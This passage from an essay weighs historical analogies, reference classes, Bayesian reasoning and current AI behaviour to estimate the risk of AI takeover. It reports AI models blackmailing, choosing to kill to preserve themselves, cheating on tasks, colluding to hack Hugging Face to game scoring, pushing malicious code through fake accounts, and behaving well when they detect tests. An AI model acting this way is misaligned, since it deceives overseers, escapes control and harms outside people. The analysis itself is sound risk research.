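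In 1901 the Royal Navy was still much stronger than the American fleet, but the minister in charge of the Royal Navy warned that the Americans could easily afford a bigger navy than Britain's. Britain's policy was to have as many battleships as the next two navies combined, and the Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the count. By 1904 its most senior admiral thought preparing for a war with America was "an utter waste of time", because Britain was bound to lose. Germany was also building a fleet much closer to Britain, and Britain had no potential ally in the Americas.

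The theory of power shifts implies that Britain should have fought earlier, while it could still win. Salisbury agreed, and regretted that Britain hadn't intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have cut American power down "to manageable proportions." Peace held in 1900 partly because Britain had missed that opportunity in the 1860s.

Scholars disagree about how much the two countries' common language and political traditions mattered. The political scientist Christopher Layne argued in 1994 that Britain backed down over Venezuela because its forces were overstretched, not because both countries were democracies. Others emphasise kinship. Arthur Balfour, who succeeded Salisbury as prime minister, said a war with America would have some of the horror of a civil war. Britain had both reasons, so this case can't show whether either would have been enough alone. That matters for AI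 because a machine trained on human writing might share our culture without having enemies elsewhere to restrain it.

Britain also gave up dominance of only one hemisphere, and it kept its independence, its government and the world's largest empire.

### How landowners gave up Parliament

Landowners dominated the British Parliament in 1830, when only about one man in eight could vote. The Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 raised the share to about one in six, one in three and then just over half. Lord Grey, the landowner who introduced the 1832 Act as prime minister, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

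Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why an elite that fears revolution would give the poor the vote instead of money. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year for ten years, of which the poor get 30. The poor are well enough organised to revolt only in the first year. A revolution would destroy two-fifths of each year's output but give them the rest, a total of 10 × 60 = 600. The elite could offer them all 100 units in the first year, but it would go back to paying 30 once the danger had passed. The poor would then get at most 100 + 9 × 30 = 370, so they revolt. If they instead get the vote and use it to secure 65 a year, they receive 650 and have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 350 instead of nothing.

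There is some evidence that fear influenced the first Reform Act. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns. Aidt (2015) compared constituencies in the 1831 election and found that voters who had seen the violence first-hand were more likely to choose candidates who favoured reform. But Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that peaceful campaigning and mass support were also important in a House of Commons vote on the bill in March 1831. Some members also backed the bill because their counties would gain seats. It survived that vote by 302 to 301, so it would be rash to conclude that elites reliably agree to such reforms.

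The change was peaceful in this report's sense, but it wasn't gentle. The courts hanged nineteen of the Swing rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia, and towns set up new police forces in the years after the first Reform Act.

Landowners gave up a lot over the next eighty years. In 1846 Parliament abolished the tariffs that had kept grain prices, and therefore farm rents, high. It later raised taxes on inherited estates. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws, after the government threatened to fill it with new members. But in the 1870s a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's land, and aristocrats remained prominent in government until the end of the nineteenth century.

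Millidge uses the landed elite as a warning in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Landowners seemed ideally placed to profit from the Industrial Revolution because they had political power and most of the capital, and factories and railways needed enormous investments. Landlords could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced beyond bare subsistence because they knew what each field would yield. But they did not know what a cotton mill would earn, so the mill's owner kept much of the gain. People who rented land or computers to AIs would have the same difficulty judging what their tenants could earn.

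Millidge guesses that existing owners usually capture less than half of the value created in a new economy. Suppose that each time total wealth doubles, whoever already owns wealth captures exactly half of the gain. The original owners' wealth then grows by half with each doubling, so after five doublings they are 7.6 times as rich but own only 24% of everything. Most British landowners likewise grew richer while their share of the total shrank, at least until cheap American grain brought down their rents in the 1870s.

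The bargain over the vote lasted because the elite couldn't easily take it back. They needed ordinary people to work in mines and factories and serve in armies long after 1832. If machines had replaced workers and soldiers by 1850, Parliament could have repealed the Reform Act with little to fear. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, people today have a reason to seek lasting legal protections, not just payments, while governments still depend on them.

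If AIs are the rising class instead, the precedent supports giving them rights early, as Salib and Goldstein propose. But Britain's new voters used the first concessions they received to win more, and AIs could do the same.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Two cases can't show how often such changes are peaceful. The best-known attempt to count them comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He calls the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one *Thucydides's Trap*, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. His project lists sixteen such cases since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. Allison thinks a challenger's rise makes war more likely. *Thucydides Trap Caveat Emptor*, a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, acknowledges that he doesn't think war is inevitable.

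The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes a search of standard histories for every case since 1500 in which the balance of power shifted rapidly between a major ruling power and a rival that could displace it. Where historians disagreed, the researchers followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

This rule leaves a lot of room for judgement. The project acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, so it relies on historians to say who was rising, and historians write more about rivalries that led to wars. The project says this doesn't cause selection bias because it set out to include every case, but it is still asking for more cases, including regional ones. For example, China's economy overtook Japan's around 2010 without a war, but the list doesn't include that rivalry.

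Individual entries are also debatable. Spain and Portugal count as a peaceful case, but they fought from 1475 to 1479, before their treaty of 1494. The project sets that war aside as a quarrel over the Castilian throne. Japan's economy was far smaller than that of the United States when it attacked in 1941, so it is hard to see how Japan threatened to displace the United States. The Cold War counts as peaceful even though Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea. The cases are also not independent, since Germany is the rising power in four of them and two ended in the Second World War.

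Hanania (2021) describes the obvious reading, a 75% chance of war between the United States and China, as naive. Even if the list is perfect, sixteen cases give only a rough estimate. A 95% *Wilson interval*, a standard range for a proportion, contains every underlying probability of war p that satisfies

|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/16).

The interval for the probability of war runs from 50.5% to 89.8%, so the record is compatible with war being barely more likely than peace or with war about nine times in ten. If overlaps between the sixteen cases mean that they carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval widens to between 41% and 93%.

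Recoding a few cases changes the estimate further:

| How we count | Wars | Share ending in war | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Count the Cold War as a war | 13 of 16 | 81% | 57–93% |
| Leave out Japan in 1941 and Sweden in the Thirty Years' War | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Add four peaceful rises that the list may have missed | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
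| Use only rivalries that began after the invention of nuclear weapons | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |

The last row has hardly any data, but it may contain the most relevant cases for two nuclear powers today. Leaders also know about the forecast and can respond to it. Lesley Kennedy reports on History.com that, at a 2026 meeting with Donald Trump, Xi Jinping asked whether their countries could transcend the trap.

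Outsiders often suffered in Allison's peaceful cases, as they did in the wars. Spain and Portugal avoided a war by signing a treaty that divided lands neither had conquered, which prepared the way for the conquests of Cortés and Albuquerque. If rival AIs settled their differences by dividing the Earth's resources, people could be in the position of the Aztecs.

### Which past events AI belongs with

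It isn't obvious that a rivalry between states is the right comparison for AI. Someone who forecasts from past frequencies has to choose a reference class, and any new event belongs to many of them. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with smokers, with runners and with 60-year-olds, and each group has a different death rate. This is the *reference class problem*, and it is especially hard for AI:

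| Treat AI as | Some past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A rising state | Allison's sixteen rivalries | War more often than not |
| A new ruling class | Britain after 1832, France in 1789, Russia in 1917 | Sometimes peace, sometimes revolution |
| An invading people | The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru | Conquest |
| A new technology | Printing, electricity, computers | No technology has ever seized power |

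Averaging the classes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the four rows imply chances of violence of 75%, 50%, 90% and 2%. Equal weights give a forecast of 54%. Putting 70% of the weight on technologies and 10% on each of the others gives 23%, while putting 70% on invaders instead gives 76%. The forecast depends mostly on the weights, which a forecaster can't get by counting cases. Choosing them requires beliefs about what AI is like, and the historical record was supposed to make those beliefs unnecessary.

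Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis." In his example, someone classed the arrival of superhuman AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have always been wrong. Other writers class it with the invention of farming or with the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky says that people who disagree about a reference class tend to stick to their own and end the discussion, whereas people who disagree about a cause can look for evidence about it.

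Yudkowsky accepts that past frequencies often predict better than detailed plans. People who want to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year, because imagining each step makes them too optimistic. But this year's shopping closely resembles last year's, and he argues that the method becomes unreliable when the new case differs more from the old ones than they differed from each other.

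### Hanson on farming and industry

Robin Hanson chose a reference class that suggests AI's benefits will be widely shared. His Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity* describes four events after which growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He thinks the advantage of being first has shrunk each time. The first humans left other apes far behind, but Britain didn't gain much over the rest of western Europe by industrialising first. He therefore expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in somebody's basement to take over the world.

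Hanson suggests three reasons for the trend. The economy now doubles within fewer generations, so a leader has fewer generations to pull ahead before others catch up. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the human brain, but people can copy inventions, so an advantage can now spread without its owners replacing everyone else. Finally, it is harder for one economy to push another aside when they depend on each other. He considers the second and third reasons more robust.

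Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry both relied on the same human brains, so they can't show what happens when brains improve. He compared Hanson's method to extending the trend in computer chips past the point where machines design them. Human engineers produced that trend, and engineers who thought a million times faster should break it. AIs might copy improvements from one another, but a person couldn't install a better brain, any more than a chimpanzee could.

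This is a strong reply to Hanson's second reason if the advantage comes from thinking better. If it comes from inventions such as medicines and better solar panels, people could still buy and use them without understanding how they work. It is less clear whether people could also use the machines' weapons and strategies.

Hanson has a fair objection to Yudkowsky's method too. Economists have tested their ideas about growth on many cases, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out himself and few other researchers used. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He wrote that for something truly new, reasoning about causes can give only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. His later near-certainty about extinction meets that standard only if the evidence for it is extremely lopsided.

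Hanson was also less sure of his pattern than his forecast might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth rates broke, Hanson put the probability of a break between a quarter and a half. If the pattern of shared gains is equally likely to break, he could keep the chance of a sudden takeover below 1% only by assuming that the chance of one after a break is below about 2% to 4%. He might have had good reasons for an estimate that low, but he couldn't have got them from the pattern.

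Newer evidence weakens the pattern itself. Geneticists have found that Europe's first farmers descended mostly from people who had migrated from what is now Turkey. Farming reached much of Europe mainly because farmers moved in, not because local foragers copied them. Industry did spread quickly within western Europe, as Hanson says, but he also notes that western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders. Industrial weapons and steamships then helped Europeans conquer most of Africa.

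Even where the gains spread widely across regions, ordinary people often waited a long time for them. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that farming brought worse health and shorter lives for thousands of years, while rulers benefited from larger populations and the wars these made possible. Hanson's later forecast also allows for big losers. In Overcoming Bias' *Flexible Law Wins*, he expects the world economy to go within about five years from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few weeks, and thinks that places with flexible laws could gain far more than others.

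### What might carry over to AI

Of all the features of the peaceful cases, AI trained on human writing is most likely to have a shared culture with humans. Such an AI could easily understand an offer and explain its own demands. But most of the wars on Allison's list were also between European states whose rulers shared a religion and were often related. Britain and the United States fought in 1812, when their cultures were at least as close as in 1900. Understanding people also helps an AI deceive them as much as it helps it bargain with them.

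Mutual need mattered more to the British landowners' bargain, because they couldn't farm, mine or fight without the people demanding the vote. Each side needed the other for generations, whereas the need between humans and AI may soon become one-sided.

The British changes were also slow. Thirty-five years passed between the first and second Reform Acts, long enough for landowners to see that they had kept their estates after more men got the vote. Britain had about forty years to get used to a larger American economy before the First World War. If AI goes from useful assistant to dominant power within a few years, people will have to make each concession before they know how the last one turned out.

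A common enemy helped bring Britain and the United States together, and American loans and soldiers later helped Britain defeat Germany. People and friendly AIs might similarly unite against a hostile AI. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had a common enemy in Hitler, and their alliance fell apart within a few years of his defeat. People who allied with AI would also risk being ruled by it, as Cortés's local allies came to be ruled by Spain.

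In both British cases, the rising side wanted things that the declining side could survive losing. Americans did not want to conquer Britain, and most of the new voters wanted cheaper bread and better wages more than they wanted to drive landowners from their homes. An AI with similarly limited aims could probably reach a settlement with people. But an AI that wanted as much land and energy as it could get would leave people nowhere to retreat to, even if it knew human history well.

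## What the behaviour of today's AI systems can show

Historical cases can't show what goals AI systems will have, and today's systems are the only ones people can observe. Most of them are polite, helpful and easy to correct. Some writers take this as good evidence that much stronger systems will be safe too, while others think it shows almost nothing. Anyone who extrapolates from weak systems to strong ones assumes that whatever makes today's systems behave well will also work in systems that have far more power and face situations nobody could test.

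### The charge that the theory can't be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore the evidence from present systems. The three founded Mechanize, an automation company that would lose business if governments stopped AI development. This financial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

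Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a theory that has passed some test on existing AI systems, not for them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. If the theory explains how training shapes an AI's goals, it should imply something about the AIs that developers have already trained. These critics consider a theory unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

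In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from cases in which Claude Opus 4 schemed and resorted to blackmail, several models chose in a hypothetical scenario to kill a person to preserve themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. They also cite Grok's antisemitic outbursts, ChatGPT's flattery, and chatbots that drove users to delusion or suicide. They say one would expect such behaviour if AIs have "alien drives" that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is typical human misbehaviour and rare.

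The first part of this reply makes the drives look less alien but no less dangerous, since Cortés's drives were human too. A system that learned from human writing will tend to fail in ways that look human, whatever causes the failure, so the resemblance doesn't help much in choosing between the two theories.

The second part is stronger, because millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, often giving them new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of these AIs to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everybody, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. However, we trust coworkers because we have long experience of people, and because nobody has rewarded this coworker millions of times for seeming generous. Yudkowsky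 and Soares point out that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence, because its makers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing."

Barnett and colleagues think training is more reliable than that. They say that someone raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to believe it too. But medieval European merchants grew up under the Church's ban on interest, and many charged it anyway, disguised as a fee for exchanging currencies. They had learned the rule, and some may have believed it, but it didn't control what they did when there was money to be made.

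### Whether a forecast of the end should predict anything sooner

Barnett had made the same complaint in 2024, in the comments under a statement of MIRI's communications strategy, which was to try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. He replied that anyone who can make such sweeping claims with high confidence should also be able to predict something new about the years before the disaster. He called it "a cop-out" to answer, as Yudkowsky usually does, that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way.

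One commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that we can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another replied that a climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious without them. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before then, even without knowing its colour. So a good theory of an outcome should usually predict some of the events leading up to it, though not all of them.

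The endpoint is sometimes easier to predict. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will still be intact after an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted examples like this, but answered that physics and chemistry give strong evidence about where things will end up, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. Even the theory of decay makes a short-term prediction, which is that about half of any large sample should decay in the first minute.

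Kokotajlo offered a better defence, arguing that evidence can test one theory against another only where their predictions differ, and that MIRI's theory and the optimists' theories make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He considers this bad luck for humanity, but no reason to think that MIRI is wrong. If he is right, nobody can test the optimists' theories in time either. His view fits the warning in MIRI's statement that nobody will be able to demonstrate the abilities that worry MIRI most until it is too late.

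This defence also limits MIRI's own case, because observations that two theories both predict can't support either of them. MIRI's confidence would then have to come entirely from reasoning about training and goals. One commenter noted, correctly, that mathematicians learn new things by reasoning alone. But other mathematicians can check every line of a proof, whereas informed people still dispute steps in the arguments about what goals an AI will end up with.

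Kokotajlo also goes a little too far in saying that the theories make the same predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the list of misbehaviour fits their theory better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, which implies that the two theories predict different behaviour from today's systems. Their theory can therefore be tested on those systems, though perhaps only weakly.

### How much friendly behaviour should change a forecast

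Bayes's rule shows how weak a test can be. Call an AI *safe* if it would still treat people well when it could overpower them, and *dangerous* if it wouldn't. Suppose that someone starts with even odds. Training rewards friendly behaviour in both cases, so suppose that a safe system behaves well in ordinary use with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.8. If the system behaves well, then

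P(safe | friendly) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

If an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe, and would misbehave with probability 0.05 if safe and 0.2 if not, then misbehaviour lowers the chance that it is safe to 20%, while good behaviour raises it to 54%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat misconduct as much stronger evidence than friendliness. But if they count misconduct as evidence of danger, they must count friendliness as some evidence of safety, because the possible changes have to average out to the original estimate. Here, an 87.5% chance of rising to 54% and a 12.5% chance of falling to 20% average out to 50%. For the same reason, Barnett and colleagues can't find years of good behaviour reassuring without counting blackmail and cheating as some evidence of danger.

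Further friendly conversations provide less evidence of safety than they would if they were independent. Ten independent observations like the first would raise the probability of safety from 50% to 85%. But if a dangerous system is friendly because training rewarded friendliness in conversations of this kind, it will be friendly in nearly all of them, so the millionth conversation adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first thousand.

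A better test would be one that dangerous systems usually fail. The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds each time.

| What people observe | Chance of a good result if safe | Chance of a good result if dangerous | Probability of safe after a good result | Probability of safe after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in ordinary use | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Behaviour in a disguised test, where misconduct would pay | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% | 7% |
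| The system's aims, read from its internal workings by a reliable method | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Nobody has the method in the last row yet. The evidence in the first row alone would move someone who is 90% sure that a system is safe to 91%, and someone who is 10% sure to 12%. This helps explain why several years of mostly helpful chatbots haven't settled the argument.

Barnett and colleagues would say that 0.8 is too high, because a system with hidden aims should sometimes reveal them. This is a good objection to the idea that today's systems already have a settled plan to take over, since weak systems are bad at lying. It has less force against the possibility that a system has no such plan now but would form one if it became strong enough for the plan to work, because that system would have nothing to reveal yet.

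### Methods that have to work the first time

Even a good test of today's systems might not show whether the same methods will work on stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before an AI can kill everyone or resist correction and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but need them to work in the second. They argue that if a superintelligence tries to kill people, it will succeed, so people get only one try.

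Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between the time before AIs could take over the world and the time after. They expect AIs to pass through a middle range, similar to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. People would see problems during that time and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found faults and corrected them, without having to solve alignment all at once.

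Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress wouldn't help much. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will one day act together to kill their masters, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues object that we can't learn anything about how to make AI safe from imaginary animals. They are right, but the argument works without the analogy, because an AI that expects to become stronger has a reason to behave well until it can win, just as a rising state has a reason to hide its strength.

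Developers can correct only the faults they find. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and that 6 of the 10 misbehave early while the other 4 wait. The developers catch the 6 and replace them with safe ones. They now see no misconduct, although 4 dangerous systems remain. Testing has removed more than half of the dangerous systems, but the clean record makes it look as if it has removed them all.

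Complicated machines sometimes work the first time. The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold in space, where nobody could repair it, and the failure of any one of more than 300 parts could have ruined the mission. The telescope worked because engineers had tested the parts on the ground and understood how conditions in space would differ. AI developers can test their systems too, but they have no comparable understanding of how an AI's behaviour will change once it could overpower people.

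People may also get more than one try. If the first AI strong enough to be dangerous faced other capable AIs that were still helping people, its attack might fail, and people could learn from it. The "one try" argument is strongest if one system pulls far ahead of the others, or if the systems people rely on for defence share the same hidden fault.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined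 the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents were not trying to conquer anyone, and Barnett and colleagues themselves count cheating for a better score among the most plausible risks from AI. But the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and they joined in partly to help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Assadi's case for AI property rights assumes that AIs will find it hard to act as a single group. Here hundreds of them cooperated for days, though they sometimes came into conflict.

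The incident also shows that a low overall rate of misconduct can be misleading. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined it. An agent's good conduct while working alone was a poor guide to what it would do after finding a group already cheating.

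Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the same contrast. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, so such incidents seem very rare. The models had also been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet.

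But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was working on a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The two rates are compatible, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such actions. The higher rate is more relevant to a forecast about powerful AI, which would often have opportunities to gain by breaking rules.

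Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. One explanation is better training, the kind of improvement that Barnett and colleagues expect from finding and fixing faults. The other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested.

If awareness of being tested explains the improvement, the tests are much weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose a dangerous system recognised the disguised test in the table 90% of the time and, whenever it did, passed as often as a safe system would. A pass would then raise the probability that a system is safe from 50% to only about 52%, rather than to 76%.

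A model that suspects it is being tested might have behaved well anyway. Researchers could learn more by making tests harder to recognise and seeing whether misconduct rises. Until they do, the improvement is good evidence of how newer models act in tests, but weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers rely on good behaviour carrying over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the latest ones. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment throughout its behaviour. The report also acknowledges that the company's judgement could be wrong, for example if models' tendencies change suddenly as they get larger, or if models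 recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their review was fairly brief and relied on material from Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

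The reason given for the low risk rating matters more to a long-term forecast than the rating itself. A system that is safe because its goals include treating people well may stay safe as it becomes stronger, but one that is safe because it can't yet do much harm becomes less safe with each improvement.

### Whether there is time to keep correcting mistakes

Barnett and colleagues' strategy needs time as well as a middle range of abilities. People have to notice a fault, find its cause, retrain the system and test it again before much stronger systems arrive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that people are getting less time to do this. After spending eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR's staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks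 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

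Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But by April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures.

Speed matters because it affects how many rounds of correction fit into the middle range. Suppose that range covers as much progress as AI developers used to make in 24 months. If progress runs at v times the old pace and each round takes c months, there is time for 24/(v × c) rounds.

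| Speed compared with the old pace | Months spent in the middle range | Rounds, if each takes 6 months | Rounds, if each takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 17 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.9 | 13 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.8 | 9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Nobody knows how wide the middle range is, so the 24 months is only an illustration. But in the table, doubling the speed does no harm if people also correct faults twice as fast, and AI might help them do that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. Progress also depends on computing power for training models and running experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. If AI helped safety researchers as much as it helps their colleagues, they might keep up.

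There are reasons to doubt that they will. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers that a computer can grade, and nobody knows how to grade whether a system would treat people well if it could overpower them. Some delays also depend on how quickly people notice that something has gone wrong. One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. At twice the old speed, AI advances as much in those seven months as it used to in fourteen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, although Anthropic's own August report had not concluded that they had.

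The time could shrink further if faster research produces AIs that speed up research even more. If progress began at 1.9 times the old pace and its speed then doubled every six months, AI would pass through the middle range in about eight months, enough time for only one six-month round. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so it isn't certain that progress will compound.

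Fast progress also makes a war more likely, because it shifts power before either side can adjust. It gives people fewer chances to find out what a system's aims are, though it doesn't make those aims worse. Developers could get more chances by waiting. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve AI models more slowly, and that METR was inside Anthropic at the time, measuring how much the company's AI development had accelerated.

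## Estimating a probability: chains of steps, surveys and track records

A forecaster has to combine the evidence from goals, bargaining, history and the behaviour of present systems into a probability. One method is to break the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

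Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He estimates the chance that by 2070 such systems will cause an *existential catastrophe*, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He splits the estimate into steps, and the probability he gives each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

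| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
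| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that happen without one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps.

Neither number is a probability of violence. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could gain much of their power peacefully, such as by selling useful goods and services, so his estimate includes some peaceful transitions. It also omits some violent ones, because he leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power.

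The product is very sensitive to the inputs. In this table the last step stays at 95%.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First five steps each 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| First five steps each 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| First two steps certain | 9.9% |
| First two steps certain, next three each 10 points higher | 17.8% |

Few people could say whether 40% or 50% better describes their view of how hard alignment is, yet a difference of that size at five steps more than doubles the final estimate. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

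AI progress since 2021 is most relevant to the first two steps. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is little doubt about the incentive to build them. Treating both steps as certain nearly doubles the estimate. A forecaster can get much above 10% only by raising the probabilities of the later steps, for example by arguing that fast progress leaves too little time to correct mistakes.

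### Steps that depend on one another

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to make events look too unlikely. His example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Once Trump had survived four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%, and he won.

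Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate a probability by breaking an outcome into a chain of steps. They estimate the later steps without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

The first error can be very large. Suppose Republican voters were equally likely to want Trump or not, and that his chance of surviving each stage was 0.9 if they did and 0.1 if they didn't. At the start, each stage looks like an even bet, and multiplying six even chances gives 1.6%. But his chance of surviving all six is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27%. Once he has survived four, voters almost certainly want him, and his chance of surviving the last two is 81%.

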